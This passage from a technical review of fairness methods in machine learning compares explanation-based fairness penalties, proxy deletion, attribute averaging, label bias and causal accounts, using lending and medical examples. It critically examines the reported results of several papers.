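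Popoola and Sheppard compared FairX with six methods: ordinary training, rank repair, separate decision thresholds for each group, and three ways of training for equalized odds. FairX had the lowest explanation disparity on all four datasets. The table shows averages over five splits of the data.

| Dataset | Disparity, ordinary | Disparity, rank repair | Disparity, FairX | F1, ordinary | F1, FairX | Equalized odds gap, ordinary | Equalized odds gap, FairX |
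|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German credit | 0.190 | 0.202 | 0.066 | 0.830 | 0.833 | 0.333 | 0.120 |
| COMPAS | 0.193 | 0.147 | 0.034 | 0.967 | 0.967 | 0.023 | 0.023 |
| Adult | 0.191 | 0.255 | 0.054 | 0.669 | 0.676 | 0.142 | 0.141 |
| Bank | 0.169 | 0.169 | 0.057 | 0.538 | 0.534 | 0.076 | 0.062 |

FairX clearly reduces the disparity it trains on and barely lowers F1. But the paper does not test FairX on a procedural measure outside its own loss, whereas Wang and colleagues and Germino and colleagues did test their methods that way. The F1 scores on German credit are also not very informative. About 70 percent of the borrowers are good risks, so a lender that approves everyone has a precision of 0.7 and a recall of 1, which gives an F1 of 0.824.

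The COMPAS results are stranger, because an F1 of 0.967 is far above what ordinary networks achieve on this dataset. Wang and colleagues found that such networks predict reoffending with an accuracy of about 68 percent. Perhaps the inputs included a column that nearly gives away the answer, such as another record of whether the person was arrested again. If so, the experiment shows little about models that have to predict reoffending from a person's history.

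Popoola and Sheppard also used COMPAS to test each part of the loss separately. Adding only the equalized odds penalty raised the disparity from 0.030 to 0.034, adding only GCIG lowered it to 0.028, and adding both lowered it to 0.023. They conclude that the two penalties work better together. However, this test is too weak to show what GCIG contributes by itself. The starting disparity of 0.030 is less than a sixth of the 0.193 they report for ordinary training in the main comparison, and is even lower than FairX's 0.034 there. This may be because the paper's text and its algorithm rescale the attributions differently. The changes are also small relative to the standard deviations in the main comparison, which were 0.018 for ordinary training and 0.006 for FairX.

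### What the group baselines penalize

A linear model makes it easier to see what GCIG measures. Integrated gradients then gives feature $j$ an attribution of $w_j(x_j-b_j)$, where $b_j$ is the baseline's value. Without the rescaling, the difference between a person's two explanations is

$$w_j(x_j-b_{0,j})-w_j(x_j-b_{1,j})=w_j\,(b_{1,j}-b_{0,j}).$$

The person's own value $x_j$ cancels out, leaving the model's weight on the feature times the difference between the two groups' averages among people with the same label. Every feature the model uses adds to the penalty if its average differs between the groups, whether it is a proxy or a legitimate predictor. Training can't change the averages, so it can bring the penalty to zero only by setting the weights on all these features to zero, which is the same as deleting them.

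The lender in the earlier example scores applicants from groups A and B on income, area and whether a friend has defaulted. If each group's averages are the same among people who repaid as among all applicants, the differences between the groups are 4 points for income, 2.4 for area and 0 for the friend's default, so income, the most defensible feature, contributes most.

The Shapley decomposition of the outcome gap assigned these same shares to the three features. In a linear model, GCIG therefore penalizes each feature's contribution to the gap between the groups' average scores, separately for people who repaid and people who didn't. This penalty is closer to an outcome measure than to a test of whether the lender treats similar people alike.

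The rescaling adds an unhelpful complication. If a model uses only income, each rescaled explanation is either +1 or −1. With baselines of $50,000 and $55,000, someone who earns $60,000 is above both and gets no penalty. Someone who earns $52,000 is between them and gets the largest possible penalty, even though the model treats both people's income in the same way.

In a nonlinear model, GCIG can also detect double standards. Suppose the model multiplies income by 0.5 or 0.3, as before, and both groups have an average income of 50. A northerner who earns 60 gets an income attribution of 5 against the northern average and 4 against the southern one. Because the averages are equal, this gap comes entirely from the model. When the averages differ, the penalty mixes the model's double standard with the difference in income.

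In May 2026, Popoola and Sheppard themselves published an argument against group-specific baselines. They proved that, for a model with roughly constant gradients, using different baselines for two matched people adds a term to the difference between their explanations. This term is the gradient times the difference between the groups' averages, so it reflects differences between the groups, not discrimination by the model. GCIG compares explanations for the same person under different baselines, so in the linear case the difference between them consists entirely of this unwanted term.

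### Matched people and one shared baseline

Their replacement, Counterfactual Explanation Consistency (CEC), again uses real partners, matching each person with someone from the other group who has the same true label and the most similar values on the financial features that experts consider legitimate. Both explanations use the same baseline, the average person with the first partner's label and group. The score is half the distance between the partners' rescaled attributions, so it ranges from 0 for identical reasoning to 1 for opposite reasoning. Training penalizes the square of this score.

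Matching on financial features alone is an improvement. Partners have similar incomes, so income adds little to the penalty, while features that differ between financially similar people add more. On Adult, the average score fell from 0.478 with ordinary training to 0.083, and F1 fell from 0.678 to 0.656. Popoola and Sheppard say training takes three to five times as long as usual.

On German credit, though, the penalty may have just stopped the model from distinguishing between borrowers. When Popoola and Sheppard trained a network with only cross-entropy and the CEC penalty, it had an F1 of 0.8235 and an equalized odds gap of exactly zero, the same figures as a model that approves everyone. Approving everyone would explain the result as well as their suggestion that consistent reasoning naturally promotes fair outcomes. They also report that larger penalties pushed the network towards giving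 nearly everyone the same prediction.

Their synthetic data expose another problem. The labels depend only on financial features and noise, and an ordinary network ranked people almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.992. Its score was still 0.293, and 39 percent of people counted as cases of hidden bias, where partners get the same prediction for different reasons. The new method lowered the score only to 0.275. Much of the score probably reflects the financial differences that remained between partners, since a model this accurate has little room to rely on anything else. *MESD* (Popoola and Sheppard, 2026) had already argued that different people's explanations should differ because their features do, and it instead compares how stable the explanations are in each group.

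### Compared with fixing flagged features

Wang and colleagues' two papers allow a rough comparison of costs, because they share six real datasets and the original networks had the same accuracy. According to the 2026 paper, deleting flagged features lowered accuracy by about 0.2 points on average across these six, and penalizing them lowered it by about 0.75. Matching the gradients lowered it by about 1 point, more than half of which came from the 3.2-point loss on Bank. (The original COMPAS and LSAT models were not the same in the two papers, since the researchers had deliberately made the 2026 versions less fair.)

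The extra loss did not bring clearly fairer reasoning. Deletion raised GPF_FAE to 1.0 or nearly 1.0 on Bank, COMPAS, Default and KDD, and matching the gradients raised it above 0.93 on the same datasets. Both methods did worse on Adult and LSAT.

Training with matched gradients is faster than flagging features and retraining without them, at least when the flagging uses SHAP. For the Adult network, training with matched gradients took 9 seconds, while flagging took 254 seconds and retraining took 4. However, the papers used different computers, and flagging with a gradient method would remove most of the difference.

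To compare the methods' precision, suppose the lender above also takes 5 points off everyone in group B. The table shows the average absolute difference in attributions for each feature, without rescaling. For the last column, suppose that applicants are matched only on income and that there are enough of them for close matches.

| Feature | Gradients of matched people | Protected attribute flipped (EDiff) | Two group baselines (GCIG) | Matched people, one baseline (CEC) |
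|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 0 | 0 | 4.0 | near 0 |
| Area | 0 | 0 | 2.4 | 3.4 |
| Friend's default | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3.2 |
| Group membership | 0 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |

Only EDiff singles out the deduction for group B, but it misses area, the proxy. CEC penalizes area, but it penalizes the friend's default almost as heavily, just because partners often differ on it by chance. A reviewer with a list of flagged features could keep income, delete area and group membership, and consider the friend's default separately. These losses allow such decisions only if someone gives each feature its own weight.

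A lender also learns little from the losses about the cause of a problem, because the software adds up the differences over all the features and the lender sees a single number fall during training. The breakdown by feature is easy to save, and Germino and colleagues plotted the features with the largest differences for two of their models, but Popoola and Sheppard leave such a diagnosis for CEC to future work. A lender who has to tell a regulator what was wrong with the old model would still need to run a test that flags features.

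If the law bars sex as an input, EDiff is not useful, because it is zero for any model that doesn't receive the attribute. The other methods need people's groups only during training, so they could be applied to such a model, although the experiments with matched gradients kept the attribute as an input.

The best reason to match whole explanations is still to correct double standards, but none of these papers tests its method on data built to contain one. A researcher could generate loan records in which past lenders gave income more weight for one group than for the other and then check whether training brings the two weights together or just shrinks both.

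## What remains when proxies and biased data are left

The fixes described so far change a model's inputs or how the model uses them, but not where different groups live, how much they earn, or how lenders and police officers treated them in the past. If a lender deletes a feature, other features can act as proxies for it. If the labels record unfair decisions, a model can learn to reproduce those decisions from almost any inputs. Deleting a flagged feature that was a good predictor can also hurt the people the deletion was supposed to help.

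### Where a deleted feature's weight goes

The synthetic dataset that Wang and colleagues built makes the first problem easy to calculate, because its labels come from a known formula. The protected attribute $x_s$ and its proxy $x_p$ each have a weight of 0.5 in that formula, and the proxy is the attribute plus random noise. Suppose someone deletes only the attribute and fits a linear model to the score behind the labels. The proxy then picks up part of the missing weight, an effect known in econometrics as omitted-variable bias:

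$$w_p'=w_p+w_s\,\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(x_s,x_p)}{\mathrm{Var}(x_p)}.$$

The fraction is the slope of the line that best predicts the attribute from the proxy. The attribute equals 1 for 60 percent of people, so its variance is $0.6\times0.4=0.24$. The noise is independent of the attribute, so the covariance is also 0.24, and the proxy's variance is 0.24 plus the variance of the noise. Wang and colleagues give the noise as 0.1 without specifying whether this is a standard deviation or a variance. The two readings give

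$$0.5+0.5\times\frac{0.24}{0.25}=0.98\qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.5+0.5\times\frac{0.24}{0.34}\approx0.85.$$

The groups' average proxy values differ by 1, so these weights are also the gaps between the groups' average scores, which differed by 1 before the deletion. By the same formulas, the expected demographic parity gap of 0.24 would fall only in the third decimal place in one case and to 0.21 in the other. Deleting only the proxy would be no better, because the attribute's weight would then rise to exactly 1.

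A neural network could recover even more than the linear formula suggests. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, a network can tell the groups apart almost without error by checking whether $x_p$ is above 0.5. If 0.1 is the variance, the same check is right for about 94 percent of people. By contrast, deleting both features cut the demographic parity gap from 0.251 to 0.015 in the deletion experiments.

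An auditor can use the same calculation to look for proxies. *What is Proxy Discrimination?* (2022) describes a series of papers that compare how much a model uses a feature with and without the protected attribute, going back at least to a report by the US Federal Trade Commission. Here the weight on $x_p$ rises from 0.50 to 0.98 when the attribute is removed, so 0.48 of it comes from standing in for the attribute. The other 0.50 is the feature's own effect on the labels, and the comparison doesn't show whether that effect is fair.

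The problem also occurs in real data. In *An algorithm for removing sensitive information*, Johndrow and Lum (2017) used criminal histories to predict who would be arrested again. The predictions still showed racial disparities when race was left out of the model. When they also removed all information about race from the other variables, the disparities disappeared, with little loss of accuracy.

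### Many weak proxies

Deleting both features works on the synthetic data because there is only one proxy and it is known. In real data, many weak proxies can add up to a strong one. For example, suppose there are two groups of equal size and 35 yes-or-no features, each with a correlation of 0.10 with group membership and otherwise unrelated to one another. Guessing someone's group from one feature is right 55 percent of the time. Going by the majority of all 35 is right about 72 percent of the time, and with 101 such features, about 84 percent. On most of their datasets, Wang and colleagues treated features with a correlation below 0.10 as fair.

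Measuring proxies jointly therefore makes sense. In *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers to predict the protected attribute from all the other features. The AUC, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect ranking, was only 0.694 for race on COMPAS, but 0.935 for sex on the Adult dataset and 0.998 for sex on a collection of chest X-rays. An X-ray has no column such as "relationship" to delete, so a fix that works through a list of features can't be applied to it.

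This measurement can indicate whether deletion is worth trying. On Adult, with marital status as the protected attribute, the AUC was 0.989, and deleting the single most correlated feature greatly reduced the gaps in positive predictions and true-positive rates. On an employment dataset from US census surveys, the AUC for race was 0.682, and the same step had hardly any effect. There was little proxy information to remove, so any gap had some other source.

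A reviewer who finds a joint proxy still has to decide which part of it to remove. In the study of violent crime described earlier, the strongest proxy combined 58 inputs. Yeom and colleagues let a reviewer exempt one justified variable. A model with many closely related inputs requires exempting several, which they leave to future work.

### How deletion can induce discrimination

In the cases so far, deleting features has failed to remove unfairness. Grabowicz, Perello and Mishra (2022) argue in *Marrying Fairness and Explainability in Supervised Learning* that it can also introduce a kind of discrimination that was absent from the original decisions.

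They imagine bank clerks who set interest rates by salary and race:

$$y=\beta_0-x_1-z.$$

Here $\beta_0$ is a base rate, $x_1$ is the applicant's relative salary, and $z$ encodes race, with positive values for white applicants. The clerks discriminate directly, but they ignore where people live. The bank now trains a model on their decisions and leaves out race, as the law requires. The data also contain $x_2$, a zip code variable that is higher for wealthy neighborhoods and has a correlation of $r$ with race. If all the variables have an average of 0 and the same spread, and salary is unrelated to the other two, the bank gets

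$$\hat y=\beta_0-x_1-r\,x_2.$$

The omitted-variable formula applies here too. People pay more under the model for living in poorer neighborhoods, although no clerk ever charged them more for that. Grabowicz and colleagues compare this to redlining, in which some banks denied loans to certain racial groups based on where they lived. The bank here may have had no such intention, and white applicants in poor neighborhoods now pay more too.

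They distinguish three ways a protected attribute can matter. Discrimination is direct if the attribute itself affects the decision. It is indirect if the decision depends on a feature whose link to the attribute is not legally acceptable. A change to a model induces discrimination if it alters the influence of a feature associated with the attribute, as happened with the zip code here.

### Averaging out the attribute

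Their remedy is to keep the protected attribute during training and remove its influence afterwards. The bank trains a model $f(x,z)$ on all the features. For each new applicant, it computes the prediction for every possible value of the attribute and averages these predictions, using the same weights for everyone:

$$\hat y(x)=\sum_z P(z)\,f(x,z).$$

In the loan example, this replaces $z$ with its average and leaves the zip code with a weight of zero. The bank doesn't need to know a new applicant's race.

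A comparison with deletion explains why this works. A flexible model trained without the attribute learns roughly

$$\sum_z P(z\mid x)\,f(x,z),$$

where $P(z\mid x)$ is the probability of belonging to group $z$ given the other features. It is also an average, but its weights depend on what the applicant's other features reveal about the group. Someone with a "white" zip code gets mostly the prediction for white applicants. Averaging with the overall shares $P(z)$ cuts that connection.

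The table applies both methods to the synthetic data, using the formula for the labels and noise with a standard deviation of 0.1.

| Model | Weight on attribute | Weight on proxy | Gap in average score | Expected demographic parity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All features | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.24 |
| Attribute deleted | none | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.24 |
| Attribute averaged out | none | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.12 |
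| Both deleted | none | none | 0 | 0 |

Averaging halves the gap. Whether to remove the other half depends on whether the proxy is an acceptable reason for the decision.

Averaging also deals with the double standard that deletion and the explanation penalty handle badly. The earlier credit model multiplied income by 0.5 for northerners and 0.3 for southerners, and 60 percent of applicants lived in the north. Averaging gives everyone an income weight of $0.6\times0.5+0.4\times0.3=0.42$, so the lender keeps income as a predictor and applies it equally.

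Grabowicz and colleagues tested the method with logistic regression. In one set of simulations, two features and the protected attribute all affected the outcome, and they gradually raised the correlation between the first feature and the attribute. When they deleted the attribute, the model relied more on that feature as the correlation rose. With averaging, the feature's influence stayed close to its level in the full model, and the demographic parity gap was smaller than with deletion.

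A second set of simulations contained no discrimination. Only one feature affected the outcome, and it correlated with the attribute. Methods that train under an outcome constraint still began to use another feature, which had no effect on the outcome, because it helped them satisfy the constraint. Two other methods used the attribute directly to favor the group with lower predictions. Averaging did neither and was more accurate than all of these methods.

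The results on real data were more mixed. On COMPAS, German credit and Adult, averaging removed the influence of the protected attribute and kept the influence of the two features most correlated with it. Most competing methods had smaller demographic parity gaps, but they achieved this by using the protected attribute or changing the influence of the correlated features, and their accuracy was significantly lower. A reader who cares mainly about outcomes could reasonably prefer these methods.

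### Objections to averaging

Averaging depends on the full model correctly separating the attribute's effect from those of its proxies, which is hard when they are nearly the same. In the synthetic data, a linear regression fitted to 800 people, the size of the German credit training set, would estimate the proxy's weight of 0.5 with a 95 percent margin of error of about 0.7, even if the score were observed directly. The estimate could easily be 0 or 1, with the attribute's weight making up the difference. This would hardly change the full model's predictions, but it would make the averaged model quite different. With 8,000 people, the margin would fall to about 0.2.

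The method also preserves any discrimination that works through other features. Suppose the clerks did practice redlining, and set rates by salary and zip code. The full model would then give race zero weight and zip code its full weight, so averaging over race would change nothing. Grabowicz and colleagues accept this limitation. Someone must first judge whether each feature's link to the protected attribute is fair, then leave out the unfair features or clean them separately. They warn that a company could skip this step and still advertise its model as fair.

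The paper's theory assumes no unmeasured common causes and that the features influence the outcome rather than the other way round. Its experiments test only logistic models. The paper also notes that developers can make SHAP show no influence for a protected attribute that a model uses. A lender also has to hold data on race or sex for training, which the law may not allow.

A simpler version from medicine uses an explainable boosting machine, which learns a separate curve for each feature and adds the curves up. *Interpretable Predictive Models to Understand Risk Factors for Maternal and Fetal Outcomes* (2023) suggests training such a model with race and ethnicity included, then flattening their curves before using it. Because the model is additive, this averages out race and ethnicity. This is easy to do, but a flat curve may be the wrong one for patients, as the diabetes example below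 illustrates.

### Fair reasoning from biased data

A model can also apply the same logic to everyone and still produce unequal outcomes if the data are unequal. In their 2025 follow-up, Wang and colleagues asked how bias in the data and unfairness in the model's reasoning each affect outcomes, and how optimizing a measure of procedural fairness differs from optimizing a measure of outcome fairness.

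To answer the first question, the researchers needed all four combinations of fair or unfair models with biased or "unbiased" data. They trained fair models by penalizing differences between the explanations for matched people, and unfair models by rewarding those differences. They made the real datasets "unbiased" by converting them into a new representation that hides information about the protected attribute. The table shows the demographic parity gaps for three of the combinations.

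| Dataset | Unbiased data, fair model | Biased data, fair model | Biased data, unfair model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.018 | 0.055 | 0.178 |
| Bank | 0.003 | 0.069 | 0.203 |
| COMPAS | 0.053 | 0.261 | 0.284 |
| Default | 0.007 | 0.058 | 0.146 |
| KDD | 0.006 | 0.026 | 0.170 |
| LSAT | 0.002 | 0.004 | 0.255 |
| Synthetic | 0.012 | 0.222 | 0.342 |

The fourth combination, an unfair model on unbiased data, needed an extra step because a model can't treat groups differently if the data contain no information about group membership. So in one version the researchers assigned everyone to a made-up group by coin toss. The groups were unrelated to anything else in the data, yet training for unequal explanations produced outcome gaps of 0.206 to 0.466, so unfair reasoning can create unequal outcomes even without biased data.

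On COMPAS, by contrast, the fair model's gap of 0.261 was wider than the 0.239 from ordinary training. The difference is small and could be chance, but the fairer process clearly did not narrow the gap. This is probably because features such as prior offenses differ between the racial groups, so the model can treat two people with the same record alike and still give positive predictions to one group far more often.

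Wang and colleagues conclude that unfair reasoning affects outcomes more than biased data does. That holds for most rows of the table, but the sizes of the effects depend on how strongly the researchers rewarded unfairness in the models and how biased the datasets were. On COMPAS and the synthetic data, most of the gap was present even with a fair model. The tiny gap on LSAT may again come from predicting that nearly everyone will pass.

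### When two biases cancel

The two sources of unfairness can add up or offset each other. To show this, Wang and colleagues again set the protected attribute's weight in logistic regressions by hand, this time to negative as well as positive values. With a weight of zero, GPF_FAE was at or near 1, but the demographic parity gap was not zero because the data favored one group. Positive weights, which favored the same group, widened the gap. As the weights became more negative, the gap first shrank and then grew again. GPF_FAE fell as the weight moved away from zero in either direction.

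In the earlier lender example, income and area give group A an average lead of 6.4 points over group B. If the lender adds 6.4 points to the score of everyone in group B, the average scores become equal. But an applicant in group B then scores 6.4 points higher than an applicant in group A with the same income, area and friends.

Methods that optimize demographic parity tend to produce this kind of solution. Wang and colleagues tried three: a penalty on the demographic parity gap, a constraint on it, and a method in which a second model is trained to predict people's group from the first model's predictions. All three reduced the gap significantly. GPF_FAE stayed near 0 on the datasets where it had been low with ordinary training. On COMPAS and LSAT, where the ordinary models had passed the test, the models' decision process became unfair. SHAP showed that the protected attribute now favored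 the disadvantaged group.

Wang and colleagues prefer to make the data unbiased first and then train a procedurally fair model on them. This approach treats any compensation for group membership as unfair, which is not always correct. If a test understates men's ability, as in the rank repair example, adding points to men's scores corrects an error. Whether a group-specific adjustment corrects an error or favors a group depends on what the features actually measure, which the attributions don't show.

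### Why changing features can't repair labels

The labels can be wrong too. Suppose two groups of loan applicants have the same true chance of repaying whenever their features are the same, but past records wrongly mark a share $f$ of group B's good borrowers as bad. Write $q(x)$ for the true chance of repayment. A model trained on these records without group membership learns

$$q(x)\,\big(1-f\,P(B\mid x)\big).$$

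The error depends on how well the features predict who is in group B. Suppose two applicants, one from each group, both have a true repayment chance of 0.60, and $f$ is 0.4. If the features predict the group perfectly, the model gives the applicant from A the correct 0.60 and the applicant from B only 0.36. If all the proxies are deleted, so that the features carry no information about the group, and the groups are equally large, both applicants get 0.48. A lender with a cutoff of 0.50 should approve both, but it would refuse the applicant from B before the deletion and both applicants after it.

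Ceccon and colleagues observed this pattern experimentally. They changed positive labels to negative in the disadvantaged group's training data, trained classifiers without the protected attribute, and tested them on the original labels. The table shows the difference in true-positive rates between the groups.

| Dataset and protected attribute | AUC for predicting the group | Gap, original labels | Gap, 20% of positives changed | Gap, all positives changed |
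|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays, sex | 0.998 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.48 |
| Violent crime in US communities, race | 0.985 | 0.33 | 0.39 | 0.67 |
| Adult, sex | 0.935 | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.55 |
| German credit, age | 0.794 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| COMPAS, race | 0.694 | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| US employment, race | 0.682 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.09 |

Biased labels did the most harm where proxies were strong. On the German credit, COMPAS and employment datasets, the advantaged group's true-positive rate also fell, as the formula predicts, so the gap between the groups grew less or not at all. On Adult, deleting the most correlated features one by one reduced the effect of the changed labels on the gap. Deleting proxies can therefore keep one group from bearing all the harm of biased labels, but it can't recover the correct labels.

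The formula is also optimistic because it assumes that labels are wrong at random within group B, but errors often correlate with features that look legitimate. If police patrol some neighborhoods more heavily, people there have more recorded prior arrests and are also more likely to be arrested again for the same behavior. Prior arrests then predict the biased label very well for people of any race. A model that gives prior arrests the same weight for everyone could get a high GPF_FAE and still overstate the danger posed by residents of those neighborhoods.

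Simply collecting more data from the disadvantaged group may not help either. Ceccon and colleagues found that removing the group from the training data entirely changed the gap little on most datasets. When a fifth of the group's positive labels were wrong, removing the group reduced the average gap in six of eight comparisons, although most of these differences were small compared with the variation between runs.

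A lender may not notice any of this, because its test data usually contain the same errors as its training data. *Patient-Centered Appraisal of Race-Free Clinical Risk Assessment* (2021) quotes other researchers' advice to focus on what an algorithm predicts instead of which variables it uses. If the target is a biased stand-in for what matters, the predictions will be biased whatever the inputs. Ceccon and colleagues likewise recommend looking for several possible target labels and choosing carefully among them. They add that data alone may not show whether a difference between groups is real or an error.

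### When a flagged feature helps the disadvantaged group

If the labels are right, deleting a flagged feature can itself do harm. The explanation test flags features regardless of which group they favor, so some may be the best evidence in favor of the disadvantaged group.

Suppose a lender's model adds half a point per 1,000 dollars of income and subtracts one point for each percentage point of debt. Group A averages 54,000 dollars in income and 32 percent in debt, while group B averages 46,000 dollars and 26 percent. Income puts A ahead by 4 points, but debt puts B ahead by 6, so B has the higher average score. If the matching is poor, the test may flag debt. If the lender then removes debt from the model, A will lead by almost 4 points, and careful borrowers in group B will lose loans they would have repaid.

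Diabetes screening is a documented example. *Reevaluating the Role of Race and Ethnicity in Diabetes Screening* (2023) compares risk models with and without race and ethnicity. The model without them underestimated the risk for Asian, Black and Hispanic patients and overestimated it for white patients. About 2 percent of Asian patients with an estimated risk of 1 percent had diabetes. The model that included race and ethnicity did not have this problem.

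Such errors can change who gets screened. *Designing Equitable Algorithms* (2023) describes a race-blind model that fails to recommend screening for a patient whose risk is high enough to make it worthwhile. For another patient, the model estimates a risk of 1.9 percent when the true risk is 1.3 percent, and recommends screening that is likely to do more harm than good. Averaging out race wouldn't help, because the average risk is wrong for both patients.

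The same applies to the maternal health models above. *Interpretable Predictive Models to Understand Risk Factors for Maternal and Fetal Outcomes* found that, after adjusting for the other features, the risk of severe maternal morbidity was highest among American Indian and Alaska Native patients and those of multiple races, although the margins of error for some groups overlapped. If a hospital flattened the model's curve for race, the model would underestimate these patients' risk.

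In diabetes screening, using race and ethnicity gains only about 1.50 dollars per person on average if a screening costs 100 dollars. This is probably because the patients whose decisions change are close to the threshold, where the benefits of screening barely differ from its costs. A hospital might decide that keeping race out of its models is worth giving up that gain. *Patient-Centered Appraisal* asks supporters of race-free models to explain explicitly why the social benefit outweighs the harm to patients' care.

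The diabetes case differs from lending in that patients and doctors both want an accurate risk estimate, whereas a borrower wants a favorable one. US lenders also generally can't use race as an input, even if it would make their predictions more accurate. Still, the case is a reason not to assume that a model with fewer flagged features is fairer to the groups concerned.

### Causal accounts of which influences to allow

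All these problems depend on why a feature is related to both the group and the outcome. Causal accounts address this with a diagram that has an arrow from each cause to its effects. The analyst then decides which paths from the protected attribute to the decision are acceptable.

In the classic example, the University of California, Berkeley admitted women less often than men, but women had applied to departments with lower admission rates. Grabowicz and colleagues recount that the process was found to be legal. In causal terms, sex could acceptably affect admission through choice of department, but not directly. Making the overall rates equal would have required admitting women more readily than men within at least some departments.

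Kilbertus (2021), in *Beyond traditional assumptions in fair machine learning*, sets out two rules for which causal paths from a protected attribute to a decision are acceptable. The first blocks every path unless it passes through a variable that someone has accepted as a legitimate reason. The second allows every path unless it passes through a proxy. The rules differ for features that nobody has classified. If sex influences occupation and occupation influences a loan decision, the first rule blocks this path until someone accepts occupation as a legitimate reason, while the second allows it until someone identifies occupation as a proxy.

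The second rule requires that changing the proxy by itself would leave the decision unchanged. This can be stricter than deleting the proxy. Suppose that living in the north of town gives people access to better jobs, which raises their income by 4,000 dollars, and that the lender's model adds half a point per 1,000 dollars. Moving a person to the north then changes their score by

$$0.5\times4+w_{\text{area}}.$$

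If the lender deletes area, $w_{\text{area}}$ is zero, but living in the north still adds 2 points to an applicant's score through income. To satisfy the rule, the lender must set the weight to −2. Two applicants with identical incomes then get different scores if they live in different areas. A test that compares matched applicants would therefore flag area as a source of unfairness, even though the lender included it to cancel the unfair effect that comes through income.

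Other methods let the analyst mark individual paths as fair or unfair. Grabowicz and colleagues object that these methods don't limit how much influence can flow along a fair path. A bank that persuaded a regulator to accept zip codes could use them as heavily as it liked, which would again permit redlining.

Their own approach to an unfair path is to correct the feature. If a variable $m$ partly reflects discrimination, they subtract only that part:

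$$m^c=m-\theta\,(z-\bar z).$$

Here $\theta$ is the effect of the protected attribute $z$ on $m$, and $\bar z$ is the attribute's average. Suppose two equally large groups, A and B, earn an average of 54,000 and 46,000 dollars, and half of the 8,000-dollar gap exists because employers pay equally skilled people in B less. The correction subtracts 2,000 dollars from everyone's recorded income in A and adds 2,000 in B, so the averages become 52,000 and 48,000. Full rank repair would close the whole gap. Grabowicz and colleagues prove that, for linear models, their approach is at least as accurate as a leading path-specific method.

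As with rank repair, the corrected income may suit an employer better than a lender. Estimating $\theta$ also requires knowing what people in group B would have earned without discrimination.

The diagram is the weakest point of any causal account. Kilbertus gives an example of two diagrams that produce exactly the same data but lead to different judgments about fairness, so even unlimited data could not show which is right. An unobserved common cause can also make a model look fair when it isn't. Kilbertus developed tools that calculate how unfair a supposedly fair model could become as the influence of such causes grows, and tried them on law school records and a survey of staff in Britain's National Health Service. With a similar analysis, a lender could report how strong a hidden cause would have to be before its model failed the lender's own fairness standard.

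## How to tell whether a fix has worked

A lender with a fairness standard needs a way to check that a repaired model meets it. Many of the studies described so far judged the repair by the same attributions that had guided it. Wang and colleagues, for instance, delete features whose SHAP attributions differ between matched people, then score the new model by how much SHAP attributions still differ between matched people.

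### One measure used twice

The table lists what guided each of five fixes and how the researchers tested procedural fairness afterwards. All of them also reported outcome gaps.

| Fix | What guided it | Procedural test afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting flagged features | SHAP attributions of matched people | The same |
| Penalizing flagged features | SHAP to flag them, gradients of the loss to reduce them | SHAP attributions of matched people |
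| Matching the gradients of similar people | Gradients | SHAP attributions of matched people |
| Flipping the protected attribute | EDiff | EDiff and GPF_FAE |
| FairX | GCIG | GCIG |

A score that guided the fix can improve without the model becoming fairer. Deleting a feature removes some of the attributions that differ most between groups from the comparison, so the score can approach 1 even if the new model relies more on income and the approval gap is as wide as before.

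Chance can also make a fix look good. An unlucky draw of pairs can lead a calibrated test to flag a feature that makes no real difference. If the auditor draws new pairs and repeats the test on the unchanged model, the flag has a 95 percent chance of disappearing. An auditor who deletes the feature before drawing new pairs will credit the deletion for the flag's disappearance. Testing the original model on the new pairs too would reveal the mistake.

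Researchers have also trained models to show low attributions for a protected attribute while their outcomes stay unfair. Wang and colleagues accept that a low attribution for the protected attribute doesn't establish that a model is fair, because the model may still use proxies for it. They reasonably reply that reducing the attribute's influence still improves the process. A lender that stops deducting points from applicants for being women has removed one unfair step, even if women still get fewer loans. But the reply assumes that a lower attribution means the model relies less on the attribute, which is in doubt. The auditor can check this by changing the attribute and seeing whether the decisions change.

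### Do procedural and outcome measures agree?

In their FairX study, Popoola and Sheppard compared the equalized odds gap with GCIG, their measure of how far explanations depend on the group baseline. The correlation was 0.244, and the equalized odds gap accounted for only 5.9 percent of the variation in GCIG. They conclude that the two metrics measure partly different aspects of a model.

The correlation is based on 140 model instances, from seven training methods on four datasets with five splits each, so many of the models learned from largely the same people. The reported p-value, 0.0037, was calculated as if all 140 were independent. The results also vary a lot between datasets.

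| Dataset | Correlation between odds gap and GCIG | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| German credit | 0.383 | 0.023 |
| Bank | 0.263 | 0.128 |
| Adult | −0.018 | 0.918 |
| COMPAS | −0.117 | 0.503 |

The correlation is probably weak partly because of noise. The ordinary network's odds gap on German credit averaged 0.333, with a standard deviation of 0.125 across the splits, and a measure that unstable is unlikely to correlate strongly with another. But German credit and Adult had the highest averages on both measures, so part of the pooled correlation may come from differences between datasets.

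On COMPAS, the average odds gap varied too little across methods to give a useful correlation with GCIG. Five of the seven methods had the same gap, 0.023, while their GCIG ranged from 0.034 to 0.193. Popoola and Sheppard take this as evidence that models with equal error rates can reach their decisions differently. But the spread in GCIG may instead be an artifact of rescaling. If one input nearly reveals the label, as the high F1 scores suggest, its value is almost the same for everyone with the same label. It would then differ little from GCIG's baselines and get almost no attribution, so rescaling would magnify features that hardly affect any decision.

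Wang and colleagues' results show more agreement between procedural and outcome fairness. All nine models they built to be procedurally unfair had a demographic parity gap above 0.10, and seven of the nine they built to be procedurally fair had a gap below 0.10. These counts overstate the agreement, because they had deliberately widened the gap for six of the unfair models. The ordinary COMPAS and LSAT models passed the procedural test despite wide outcome gaps. They conclude that the two kinds of fairness often coincide and sometimes conflict. An auditor therefore can't use either as a substitute for the other.

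### Equally faithful explanations

*Fairness and Explainability* measures whether a model's explanations are equally good for both groups, not whether its reasoning is the same for both. An explanation counts as good if it is faithful, which the researchers test by hiding the feature it ranks highest and checking whether the model still predicts correctly. They then take the top $K$ percent of explanations. $\Delta_{REF}$ is the difference between the groups in the share of people who have a top explanation, and $\Delta_{VEF}$ is the difference in the average quality of those top explanations.

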